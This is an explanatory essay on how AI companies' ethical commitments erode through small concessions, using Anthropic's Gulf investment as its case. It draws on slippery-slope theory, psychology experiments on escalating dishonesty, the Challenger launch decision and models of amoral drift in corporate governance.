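# Gradual erosion of ethical commitments in AI companies: how small compromises accumulate and whether they can be resisted

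## What gradual erosion is and how it differs from ordinary revision

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made public promises about their conduct. Some have said which customers they will refuse or which tests a model must pass before release, and others have said that a public mission comes before profit. Many have since loosened those promises. Gradual erosion is loosening in steps, each small or made for a reason, until the company reaches a position it would have refused to adopt all at once. It is hard to tell from ordinary revision, because companies also change their rules when they learn that the old ones were wrong.

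Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went through a short sequence of this kind with investors from the Gulf states. In March 2024, bankers were looking for buyers for the 8% of Anthropic that the collapsed crypto exchange FTX still owned. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money on national security grounds, according to unnamed sources cited by CNBC and reported by The Block. In a memo to staff that leaked in July 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei explained why the company would now seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a "pretty difficult principle" for a business, as quoted in The American Bazaar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the change an ethical reversal.

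Qatar's sovereign wealth fund then joined three successive funding rounds, of $13 billion in September 2025, $30 billion in February 2026 and $65 billion that May, according to Darasha's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. MGX, an investment firm backed by the Abu Dhabi state, helped lead the February round, joined the May one and bought more when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. After the first day's trading, MGX had a paper gain of roughly $20 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026). In June, The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) had described the Emirati stake as probably small, with limited influence. By November, an MGX spokesperson said the firm was among Anthropic's largest institutional investors.

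### The terms

A commitment is a company's public statement, made before the situation arises, that it will or will not do something. Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money does not meet that definition. It was reported through unnamed sources and concerned one country, although Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) says the company turned down money from the whole region, on moral as well as security grounds. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had made a looser statement, that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. Anthropic therefore moved far from its reported position but did not break a published commitment.

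A concession is a single change or exception that weakens a commitment. It can be easy to miss, such as replacing "must" with "may" or dropping one item from a list of dangers to test for. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of AI developers' safety policies and looked for changes in six respects: the scope of a commitment, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, and the consequences of a bad result. If an edit tightens a commitment in one respect and loosens it in another, Zhu counts the commitment as weakened, which is a strict and debatable rule.

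Gradual erosion, or drift, is a series of concessions that add up to something the company would have refused if asked for all of it at the start. Nobody asks at the start, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as an early refusal of something smaller or a founder's statement of what the company would never do. This definition does not specify what caused the drift or whether the company's final position is worse than its original one.

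A commitment device is an arrangement, set up in advance, that penalises breaking a commitment or makes breaking it impossible. A smoker who wants to quit could set one up by giving a friend $1,000 to keep if she lights another cigarette, whereas announcing that she is quitting is only a commitment. Companies mostly look for such devices in law. One option is a nonprofit parent, an organisation without shareholders that controls a for-profit company. Another is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on testing its models for severe risks and on what it will do if it finds them. On its own, it is only a commitment, because the developer can usually rewrite it.

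### Three explanations of the same record

Suppose a company makes a small concession one year and a larger one the next. One explanation is a slippery slope, in which the first concession made the second more likely. The law professor Eugene Volokh defines the term similarly in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), as a case where a decision you might find appealing materially increases the probability that others will later make one you oppose.

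The cause may also be outside the company, such as a competitor, an investor or a government that wanted B all along. The company would then have given way on B even if it had held firm on A. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call the tendency of companies to shed social aims under market pressure "amoral drift", an idea that doesn't require one concession to cause another.

The promise may also have been a mistake. The company may have set a threshold at the wrong level, or promised a test that turned out to measure nothing useful, in which case A and B are both corrections. Correcting such mistakes is learning, and a company that never did so would be worse.

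Amodei's memo fits all three. He wrote that access to Gulf capital brought "a very large benefit", which is pressure. In a passage The Intercept quoted, he conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over Anthropic. A shareholder whose money the company wants again is well placed to ask for more, which is how a slope would work. His complaint that the old principle was unworkable is at least phrased as learning.

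The best way to separate a slope from pressure is to find a company that faced the same pressure but refused the first compromise, A. If there is a slope, a company under that pressure is more likely to make the later compromise, B, if it has already made A. If pressure alone explains B, having made A makes no difference. So a company that refused A but did B at about the same time as everyone else is evidence against a slope. A company that refused both is evidence for one, but weaker evidence, because whatever led it to refuse A may also have led it to refuse B. In the Gulf case, the comparison tends to favour pressure. Semafor noted that MGX also holds stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so Anthropic ended up in the same position as its main rivals.

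Timing also helps distinguish a slope from a response to outside pressure. Concessions that come from pressure should cluster around outside events (a rival's new model, a funding round, an official's demand) and should stop, or even reverse, when the pressure eases. On a slope, concessions continue even when the pressure stays constant. People who want B should also cite A as a precedent, and B should meet less argument inside the company than A did. Internal documents would show this best, but outsiders rarely see them.

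Revision that comes from learning leaves different evidence from erosion. There should be a finding that predates the change and would persuade someone with no money at stake. Some corrections should tighten the rules, unless the company's early mistakes were all on the side of caution. The company should also have little reason to hide the change. Zhu draws on two theories of organisations to explain why a company's summary of changes might leave some out. If the people who write the summary know only their own part of the document, there will be gaps, but they will favour no direction. If the organisation is keeping up an appearance that its conduct no longer matches, unfavourable changes will be harder to see than favourable ones. Zhu found that developers' own accounts omitted weakenings more often than strengthenings, which fits the second explanation better, though it doesn't prove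 that any particular weakening was unjustified.

These explanations can all be true of the same company. A company may make its first concession under pressure, and that concession may make it more likely to give in to pressure later.

### How one step can make the next more likely

Volokh wrote about legislatures and courts. He thought much of his analysis might carry over to executive decisions but did not pursue this, so applying it to companies extends his argument. His running example is whether gun registration would lead to gun confiscation. He lists six routes from one to the other and finds only two fairly plausible. The two are that the government would know which houses to search and that registration may provide legal grounds for searching them. He also allows that a first step can make the next one less likely. The term "slippery slope" covers several mechanisms, and whether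 each one applies has to be shown case by case.

Tolerance of small changes is the mechanism that carries over most easily to AI companies. People have limited time and save it for big decisions, so they let minor changes pass or defer to whoever proposed them. Anyone who fights a minor change risks looking like an extremist. Journalists also lose interest, because by the sixth or seventh step the changes are no longer news. A board member who reads a long policy once a year, or an engineer with a release to finish, is in much the same position as the busy voter Volokh describes.

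Shifts in attitude work differently, because people come to believe that the next step is right. Volokh attributes this to what he calls the is-ought heuristic, by which people assume that if a rule exists, sensible people presumably thought about it and their reasoning is probably sound. He conjectures that the effect is strongest when people have no firm view of their own, trust the institution and find the subject technical, conditions that fairly describe a new employee reading a safety framework. People may also attach a broader principle to an exception than its makers intended. Some will think cameras that photograph drivers running red lights are justified because the police may photograph offenders, while others will think they are justified because the government may record anything in public, which would also justify cameras on every street. Likewise, a company might let one agency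 use its model for defensive work and find two years later that its staff remember this as a decision to work with governments in general.

A concession can also change who gets to decide. Volokh imagines a public split evenly between gun owners, 20% of whom favour a handgun ban, and non-owners, 75% of whom do. The ban has 47.5% support and fails. A modest law then discourages new buyers until owners are 40% of the public. Support rises to 53% and the ban passes, although neither group has changed its views. A company can shift in the same way if the people who objected to the first concession resign, or if that concession brings in shareholders who would profit from the next.

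Once a company has built the secure servers and hired the lawyers to serve one sensitive customer, serving another is cheaper.

Psychologists have looked for some of these effects in the laboratory, while philosophers have mostly asked whether slippery slope arguments are sound. Their main objection is that such arguments leave out the intermediate steps. To show that A leads to E, a critic must establish a causal link from A to B, another from B to C, and so on to E. If each of the four links has a 0.8 probability of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), accept the modest claim that one step makes the next more likely, though not necessarily very likely and certainly not inevitable. Another objection is that people can stop at A because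 a principled line separates it from B. Volokh answers that the argument depends on whether the people who make the later decision will in fact stop there.

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), David Enoch applies the slippery slope argument to itself. Slope arguments depend on our being bad at keeping to distinctions. If we are, we will also be bad at distinguishing sound slope arguments from unsound ones, so by the same reasoning we ought not to start using them. For AI companies, I take this as a practical warning against treating every edit as the first step to ruin.

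That caution can also block good changes, because people fear what might come after them. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. One of his remedies is a firm limit on later changes. A voter who is sure that the constitution forbids a gun ban can accept gun registration more calmly. A commitment device could do the same for a company, since critics have less reason to fight each adjustment if the directors cannot cross the outer limit by themselves.

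### Ten small steps

The oldest form of slope argument is the sorites, the puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing enough grains leaves no heap. A review process can have the same problem. Suppose a company's safety standard scores 100 on a 100-point scale of strictness. Reviewers compare every revision with the version then in force and object only if the score falls by more than 5 points. If the company proposes ten revisions in a row that each lower the score by 4 points, the reviewers will object to none of them, and the standard will fall to 60.

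| Revision | Score afterwards | Fall from last version | Fall from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 92 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 60 | 4 | 40 |

All ten revisions pass, and the standard falls from 100 to 60. The same reviewers would have rejected a single proposal to make that change. If they compare each revision with the original text instead, they reject the second one, because it would put the standard 8 points below the original and the limit is 5. The standard stays at 96. In general, *n* revisions can lower the standard by up to 5*n* points when reviewers compare each one with the version before it, but by no more than 5 points in total when they compare each one with the original.

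The reviewers in this example are as strict at the tenth revision as at the first, and nobody is greedy or worn down. Passing one 4-point change doesn't make later ones more likely to pass, but it does change which levels the company can reach. A direct move from 100 to 92 would have failed, but the first revision made 92 attainable, which is enough for a slippery slope in Volokh's sense.

If the company discovers that its original standard was 20 points too strict, a hard cap of 5 points on the total change would preserve the mistake. It makes more sense to require a review once the total passes 5 points, with reviewers judging the whole change from the original as one decision. If they approve 80 as the new baseline, they have at least approved a 20-point change knowingly.

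Real commitments have no score, so they have to be compared by their wording. Zhu matches each commitment with its counterpart in the next version, which shows where a company weakened its commitments. Measuring how far the company has moved overall also requires comparing the first version with the latest.

A case study therefore has to begin with the original wording of the company's promise and the date it was made. It then has to cover the pressure on the company when it changed course and the reason it gave, which is more convincing if it rests on something the company could not have known when it made the promise. It also has to cover what was meant to hold the company to its promise and what happened, including any later demand the company refused. Volokh himself suggested case studies of slippery slopes that looked plausible but never materialised, and without those there is nothing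 to compare the failures with. In the Gulf case, as CNBC's sources described it, the 2024 refusal rested only on a decision by executives, which executives could reverse.

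## Experiments on how small wrongs grow

In a laboratory, researchers can let one group take a small wrong step, keep another group from taking it, and then offer both the same large one. Company histories rarely allow this comparison. If the researchers assign people at random, the groups should not differ in character. Several teams have run experiments roughly like this since 2009. Their results conflict, and one of the two people who wrote the earliest study has disowned it.

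### Approving inflated estimates

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, tested whether people who check others' work approve inflated figures more readily when the inflation is gradual. Participants saw photographs of a jar holding about $10 in pennies, each with an estimate of the contents. To approve an estimate, they signed a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. For one group, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and jumped to $14 in the eleventh. For the other, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in the eleventh. From then on, both groups saw the same jars and figures.

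The pay gave approvers a conflict of interest like an auditor's. They earned 4% of any estimate they accepted, but one time in ten a computer checked the figure, and they lost $5 if it was more than 10% off. Accepting a $14 estimate earned 56 cents and carried an expected penalty of 50 cents if the figure was false, so an approver who knew it was false could expect to gain only 6 cents by accepting it.

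In every version of the experiment, the gradual group approved more of the inflated estimates:

| Study | Participants | Approvers' pay | Gradual group approved | Abrupt group approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | Share of accepted estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 | 74 | Share of accepted estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3 | 148 in total | Share of accepted estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3 | (as above) | Flat fee | 31% | 16% |
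| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

Gino and Bazerman concluded that people partly fail to notice slow erosion. In the second study, participants later made their own estimates and earned money only if these were accurate. The gradual group's guesses averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. A more mundane explanation is that the gradual group had lost track of what $10 in pennies looks like. Someone who approves a false figure while trying to get it right has made a mistake, and calling that a moral compromise is a stretch.

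The effect may not exist. Bazerman wrote in February 2025 that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors' *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, a page where Gino's collaborators record where their data came from. According to the page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

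The misconduct findings against Gino concern other papers. In 2023 Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, presented evidence of fraud in four of her articles, beginning with the post *Clusterfake*. Its writers said they believed many more of her papers contained fake data. Harvard Business School's investigation concluded that she had "committed research misconduct intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly" in the four, according to the Atlantic article *The Fraudulent Science of Success*. Gino has denied it. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, and no investigation has found that anyone fabricated its data. But a replication failed, and the paper's last defender has no raw data to check and no longer defends it. The paper should therefore be given almost no weight as evidence.

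### Cheating for rising rewards

*The Slippery Slope* (Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2015) studied people who do wrong rather than people who observe it. In one experiment, participants worked through three rounds of problems and could cheat for money. One group could earn 25 cents a problem by cheating in the first round, rising to $2.50 by the last. The other group had no chance to cheat until the last round, when the reward was also $2.50 a problem. In that round, about 60% of the first group cheated, compared with about 30% of the second, according to the researchers' description quoted by Big Think.

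Participants were randomly assigned to be tempted in earlier rounds or not, and all of them faced the same temptation in the last round. But half of the gradual group had already cheated for 25 cents, and that share rose by only ten percentage points as the reward rose tenfold. It is harder to explain why so few of the abrupt group cheated for the full reward.

Welsh and colleagues argue that people who cheat a little find excuses for it, then reuse those excuses when the stakes rise. Alternatively, the gradual group may have learned that cheating was safe. After two rounds in which nobody objected, cheating in a third looks less risky, even to someone who still thinks it is wrong. A company that softens a rule and hears no complaint learns something similar.

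The team ran four studies using three tasks, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes one study in which people who thought about risks and bad outcomes just before the chance to cheat did not gradually cheat more. Gino did not co-write the paper, but she later wrote a popular article about it, *How unethical behavior becomes habit*, with two people who did. The findings against her do not involve the paper's data.

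A statistical check of 99 articles on dishonesty found a low expected replication rate and signs that many studies with disappointing results were never published. Although this finding isn't specific to Welsh and colleagues, it suggests that their 30-point gap is more likely to shrink than to grow if someone repeats the experiment.

### Lies that grow with practice

In *The Brain Adapts to Dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) measured dishonesty trial by trial. They asked 55 people to advise a partner, secretly an accomplice of the researchers, on how much money was in a jar of pennies. Each block had 60 trials. In some blocks, exaggerating earned the adviser more at the partner's expense. In others, it benefited both of them, or it helped the partner and cost the adviser. The partner supposedly thought that accuracy paid them both. The researchers used a separate block, in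 which accuracy did pay both, to get each adviser's honest opinion of each jar, and they counted any exaggeration beyond that as dishonesty.

When exaggerating earned the adviser money, the exaggerations grew over the trials. The correlation between trial number and the average size of the lie was 0.66 when the partner lost out and 0.83 when the partner also gained. Averaging over 55 people smooths out most individual variation, so these figures make the increase look steadier than it was for any one person. The lies did not grow when they cost the adviser money. In a follow-up with 25 people, participants started out about equally dishonest for their own benefit and for their partner's, but only the self-serving lies grew.

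Twenty-five of the original participants did the task in a brain scanner. The amygdala, a region that responds to emotional events, reacted less to a given amount of self-serving dishonesty as the block went on. The more the reaction fell from one trial to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) noted in a commentary that the payouts varied at random, so participants were not simply getting used to the reward. The link between brain response and later lying had a p-value of 0.021, which is reasonable but not strong evidence from 25 people. Garrett and colleagues themselves treated the idea that a weaker signal meant a weaker feeling as speculation.

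In the first study of *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), by contrast, dishonesty tended to decline over time. The paper suggests that pay might explain the difference, because participants were rewarded for every correct trial, while Garrett and colleagues paid for one trial drawn at random. The trend emerged from exploratory analysis and the task was different, so the result is a reason to doubt that dishonesty generally escalates, but not a failed replication.

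Dan Ariely, one of the amygdala paper's four authors, has faced questions about car insurance data in a 2012 paper he wrote with Gino, Bazerman and two others. The paper reported that people are more honest if they sign a form at the top. In 2021 Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. Ariely, who had supplied them, denied fabricating them, and the journal retracted the paper. (A different experiment in the same paper is one of the four cases against Gino.) Ariely helped design the experiments in the amygdala study, but Garrett collected the data and analysed them with Tali Sharot, so the insurance affair gives no particular reason to distrust the result.

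### A cliff instead of a slope

Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite of what the slope metaphor predicts. In their first study, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding against a rival for a contract worth $120,000. Neither side could bid more than $50,000, and equal bids split the contract. A player could bribe the official in charge to award them the whole contract when bids tied.

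Some players could bribe the official only with a paid holiday, which won them every later tie. Others could start with a banquet, which won them some of the ties, and then move up to the holiday. The total cost was the same either way, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. The odds of paying for the holiday were 4.82 times higher among players who had no banquet option, according to Jacobs in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*. For example, if 20% of players with the banquet option had paid for the holiday, about 55% of those without it would have done so.

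Three more studies showed the same pattern. One added a route in which the second bribe was milder than the first. In another, players received real money in proportion to their winnings, and in the last, humans played every role for larger sums. The researchers also made their data and materials public, which matters because missing data have done so much damage in this field.

Welsh and colleagues found more cheating when temptation grew gradually, while Köbis and colleagues found more corruption when the opportunity came abruptly, and the two effects were about the same size. Differences between the tasks may partly explain this. Cheating on a third set of problems repeats the same act, while moving from a banquet to a holiday requires a new decision to corrupt someone. Köbis suggested that people making such decisions in quick succession are reluctant to be corrupt repeatedly and would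 rather take the whole benefit in a single act. *Leaping into Corruption*, which he wrote with two co-authors for Scientific American, adds that a single sin is easier to pass off as a one-time thing.

A slope in Volokh's sense can coexist with a finding that most serious wrongdoing comes suddenly. Suppose 60% of people would accept a small bribe scheme, and 60% of those would go on to accept a large one. Then 36% of people end up in the large scheme. If 50% would accept the large scheme when offered it directly, the direct offer leads more people into serious corruption, even though those who have taken the small step are more willing than average to take the next. Small steps can make individuals worse and still screen out some people who would have accepted the large scheme directly. This may not fully explain the result Köbis and colleagues report, because they describe their comparison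 as one with players who had already engaged in minor corruption.

*Crimes and misdemeanors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, calls the evidence for the slippery slope mixed and notes that one act of misconduct leads some people to do good deeds that make up for it.

### Not noticing and finding excuses

Psychologists have two main accounts of how people's thinking changes as small wrongs accumulate. Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick proposed one of them, ethical fading, in 2004. In ethical fading, a person stops noticing the moral side of a decision and sees only a business or technical question. An engineer approving a release, for example, thinks about test scores and the deadline, and it never occurs to her that a promise is at stake. Bland language and habit both contribute to this. People judge new practices against past ones, so if last year's conduct was acceptable,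 they assume that something slightly different this year probably is too.

In Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, people do see the moral question but find reasons not to feel guilty. They tell themselves that nobody got hurt, that everyone does it, that somebody else made the decision, or that a rival would do worse. An excuse that worked once can be stretched to cover something a bit more serious. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) lists gradual change among the conditions that researchers think make disengagement easier.

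The evidence for fading is the weaker of the two. In their third study, Gino and Bazerman asked participants to complete word fragments such as "FR___". The gradual group wrote an average of 0.96 words like "fraud", against 1.34 in the abrupt group. This would fit people who had stopped seeing an ethical issue, but the result now has the same problems as the rest of the paper. The players in the bribery game still saw the ethical issue. They rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery but went ahead anyway.

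What a company should do depends on which account is right. If the problem is fading, a timely reminder ought to help. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Ariely reported in 2008 that people cheated less after trying to recall the Ten Commandments, but 25 laboratories repeated the experiment with 5,786 participants and found no such benefit. If people are making excuses, they already know the rule, and it would be more useful for someone with no stake in the answer to test their reasons.

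### The Challenger launch and company accounts

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records of the decision to launch for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to a schedule.

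The original design did not allow for any hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned part of one. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, tested how much damage a ring could take and still seal, and they decided there was a comfortable margin. They then came to expect damage within that margin. When they found more damage on later flights, they looked for a cause, extended the analysis and accepted the risk again. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, they found soot beyond a primary ring. That April a primary ring failed to seal and gas reached the backup, but NASA kept flying the shuttle.

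Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. A group sees results that depart from its own standard, finds a reason to accept them, and from then on uses the new level as the standard. The engineers faced the same problem as reviewers in the experiment with ten small revisions. Nobody had to hide anything, and each decision came with tests, a written rationale and a signature.

On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest temperature in their experience. NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. When they discussed temperature, both sides looked only at flights with damaged rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also included the flights without damage. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four flights at 63°F or colder. Seeing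 this pattern required reviewing the whole record, which people have little reason to do when they compare each problem with the previous one.

Vaughan's argument is persuasive about how the standard moved between 1981 and 1985, but less so as a complete account of the night before the launch, when a Thiokol executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That sounds like ordinary pressure from a customer. She also studied only one case, which she chose because it ended in disaster. Engineers routinely accept small anomalies on complicated machines, usually without harm, and nobody has counted how often.

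In *Executive overconfidence and the slippery slope to financial misreporting* (2012), the accounting researchers Catherine Schrand and Sarah Zechman examined 49 firms that had faced enforcement action from the US Securities and Exchange Commission over misstated accounts. In about a quarter, the misstatements met the legal standard for intent. In the rest, the first misstatement reflected optimism that was not necessarily deliberate, but it made the firm more likely to misstate on purpose later. Firms with overconfident executives were more likely to make this kind of first misstatement.

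A hypothetical firm shows why the amounts grow. Its true profit is $100 million a year, but in the first year it reports $105 million because managers honestly expect some doubtful customers to pay. The customers don't pay, so in the second year the firm has to write off the missing $5 million. That leaves $95 million, so to report $105 million again, it must overstate profit by $10 million. In the third year it has to write off that $10 million and needs an overstatement of $15 million. The overstatements grow even if no one's conscience weakens, because each year the firm must either admit the last one or make a larger one.

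If business had improved, the same optimism would have proved justified, and regulators would not have pursued the firms. Schrand and Zechman's 49 firms therefore help explain how misreporting tends to begin, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often optimism leads to it. AI companies also make forecasts to investors, and a forecast that depends on sales to a customer the company has promised not to serve would create the same sort of obligation.

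### What carries over to a company's policy

None of the experiments described here tested a situation like a company loosening a safety policy. The laboratory participants cheated alone, for small sums, and knew they were misleading someone. When a company loosens a safety policy, the change usually passes through several people over weeks or months, ends up in a public document and comes with an argument. Often the argument is good enough that informed outsiders disagree about whether the company has done anything wrong.

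Publishing a policy should make gradual erosion harder in some ways, because critics can compare the old text with the new. Participants in the jar experiment could not go back and check the first photograph. The months between revisions might also undo the kind of numbing that happens over 60 trials in a scanner, though Garrett and colleagues could not test this.

Acting as a group could make moral disengagement easier. Bandura listed spreading responsibility as one of the ways people disengage, and committees spread it among their members. Having to argue for a change exposes bad reasons to criticism, but moral disengagement depends on reasons, and a company can pay people to write them. Once published, those reasons can be reused to justify the next revision.

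Garrett and colleagues reported, almost in passing, that lies grew when they benefited both the adviser and the partner, as well as when they benefited the adviser alone. This may be the result most relevant to AI companies. Employees with shares in an AI company are often in a similar position, since a looser policy can make them richer and they may sincerely believe that it also helps the public. The comparison covers only the incentive, because employees who sincerely believe this are not lying. Still, it suggests that a real benefit to others does not protect against drift if the people deciding also gain.

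Vaughan's engineers, with their meetings, test results and written justifications, most resemble the staff of an AI company. But her study has no control group, unlike the bribery game, which is much less like a company. Even so, the game's results are a good reason not to watch only for small edits. A board could compare every revision of its policy with the original text and still approve, in one meeting, a single contract large enough to make the policy irrelevant.

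## How investors, staff and suppliers push a company towards profit

Habit and excuses help explain how people come to accept a weaker rule, but somebody usually has to want it first. In a company, that is often someone who earns more when profits rise. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, built a model in which such a person gets his way even though most shareholders would vote against him.

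### Amoral drift

The company in the model can operate in a clean way or in a dirty way that earns more but harms people outside the company. Its shareholders care about harm to others only when they feel responsible for it. Such a shareholder might own shares in a tobacco company without feeling guilty and still vote, if asked, against selling cigarettes to children.

In their numerical example, the clean way earns $100 and does no harm, while the dirty way earns $150 and does $60 of damage. The extra profit is $50, so the dirty way leaves the world $10 worse off. If these amounts are per share in a company with a million shares, a shareholder who owns one share and counts each dollar of harm as a loss of 90 cents would value the clean way at $100 and the dirty way at $150 − (0.9 × $60) = $96. She would vote clean if her vote decided the outcome. In general, a shareholder with the deciding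 vote chooses the clean way if the weight she gives to harm exceeds the extra profit divided by the harm, which here is 50/60, or about 0.83.

Now a bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for every share. The shares are worth $100 while people expect the company to stay clean, so the premium is $20. He will buy whatever shares people offer him, even if he ends up without a majority. If he does get a majority, he will force the remaining shareholders to sell at $110 a share.

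| Outcome of the bid | She sells | She keeps her share |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | $120 | $100 |
| It succeeds | $120 | $110 |

She does better by selling in both cases. The harm gives her a reason to keep her share only if that share might decide whether the bid succeeds. Suppose the chance of that is one in a thousand. She then weighs $54 × 0.001, or about 5 cents, of expected harm against a gain of at least $10, so she sells. She would keep her share only if the chance were at least around one in five. The other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder pays $120 a share for a company that will earn him $150 a share.

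Directors who expect a bid can switch to the dirty method themselves, which raises the share price to $150 and leaves a bidder with nothing to gain. The company stays independent but the damage happens anyway, which Hart and Zingales call amoral drift.

In the model, there is no opposing pressure to make a dirty company clean. A bidder who wanted to clean one up would have to pay $150 for shares that would then be worth $100, and other people who dislike the pollution would rather someone else took that $50 loss.

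The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should make money and leave good works to individuals and governments. On that view, a shareholder should take the profit from a harmful decision and spend it on repairing the harm. Hart and Zingales agree when money can undo the harm. Suppose the decision earns her an extra $50 and does $60 of damage, all of which a $40 donation would repair. She could donate the $40 and leave everyone at least as well off. But repair may cost more than the extra profit, or be impossible. Walmart's shareholders could give their dividends to gun control groups, but they might achieve more if the shops stopped selling high-capacity magazines.

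According to ProMarket, the result depends on how shareholders think about responsibility. A follower of Kant would ask what would happen if everybody sold, and so treat her own choice as if it settled the outcome. She would keep her share, because selling would be worth $66 ($120 − $54), less than the $100 from keeping it.

Hart and Zingales also doubt that takeovers are as dangerous as they once were. American law now makes it hard to pay shareholders who refuse to sell much less than those who agree. Many boards can also use a poison pill, which in effect forces a bidder to win a shareholder vote first. In that vote, our shareholder would choose the clean way. Some drift may persist because directors believe, mistakenly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a duty to maximise share value.

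Competition can reduce the profit that shareholders give up by avoiding harm. Suppose a company can make 25 units, at $6 each by a dirty method or $8 each by a clean one. At a price of $10, the dirty method earns $100 and the clean method $50, so staying clean costs shareholders $50. If rivals push the price down to $7, the clean method loses money and the only harmless option is to close. But the dirty method now earns just $25, so closing costs shareholders less than staying clean used to. Hart and Zingales therefore reject the simple claim that competition drives out good behaviour. They add the large caveat that managers and workers may want the company to survive for its own sake. In an AI company, that wish will be especially strong if its leaders believe the public is safer when their company keeps competing.

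### Staff and suppliers who own shares

A hostile bidder would fail to take over Anthropic. When the company listed in November 2026, its seven co-founders kept 50.1% of the votes and a trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI limited its investors' power by putting a nonprofit in charge. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that both companies protected themselves against the wrong people.

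Young companies have little cash and struggle to get bank loans, so they pay for scarce resources with shares. For an AI company, these resources are expert engineers and computing power. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell their shares or complain, but an engineer can also leave for a rival, and a supplier can withdraw its computers. The chapter uses the term "superstakeholder" for an employee or supplier who has this leverage and a large claim on future profits, and who keeps that leverage even if shareholders lose power.

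Owning shares also changes how staff feel about risk. Suppose a company must choose between a safe plan that makes it worth $100 billion and a gamble with equal chances of $250 billion and bankruptcy. An employee who receives only a salary has nothing to gain from the gamble and might lose her job. A colleague who owns 0.01% of the company would have $10 million under the safe plan and an average of $12.5 million under the gamble. Unless she is cautious, she will favour the gamble, particularly if another laboratory would quickly hire her.

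The chapter's main example is the OpenAI board's firing of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which was an investor in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, and Altman returned within days. Staff had money at stake, since a share sale a few months later valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year before. But people who admired Altman, or who thought the board had made a serious mistake, would have made the same threat without owning any shares. The chapter describes its account as speculative.

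Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes, and employees other than the founders vote only on a narrow set of issues, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. This gives the company limited protection from pressure towards profit, because partners and employees can threaten to leave whether or not they can vote. Employees' votes may also matter a great deal on one of those issues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

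### What talent and computing cost

Reporters found figures for both pressures in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before its listing. Comparable figures for its private rivals are harder to find, so this section uses Anthropic as its example.

*Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 staff in a single quarter. That is roughly $108,000 per person per month, nearly two-thirds of it in stock. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that stock pay rose from $286 million in the first half of 2025 to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

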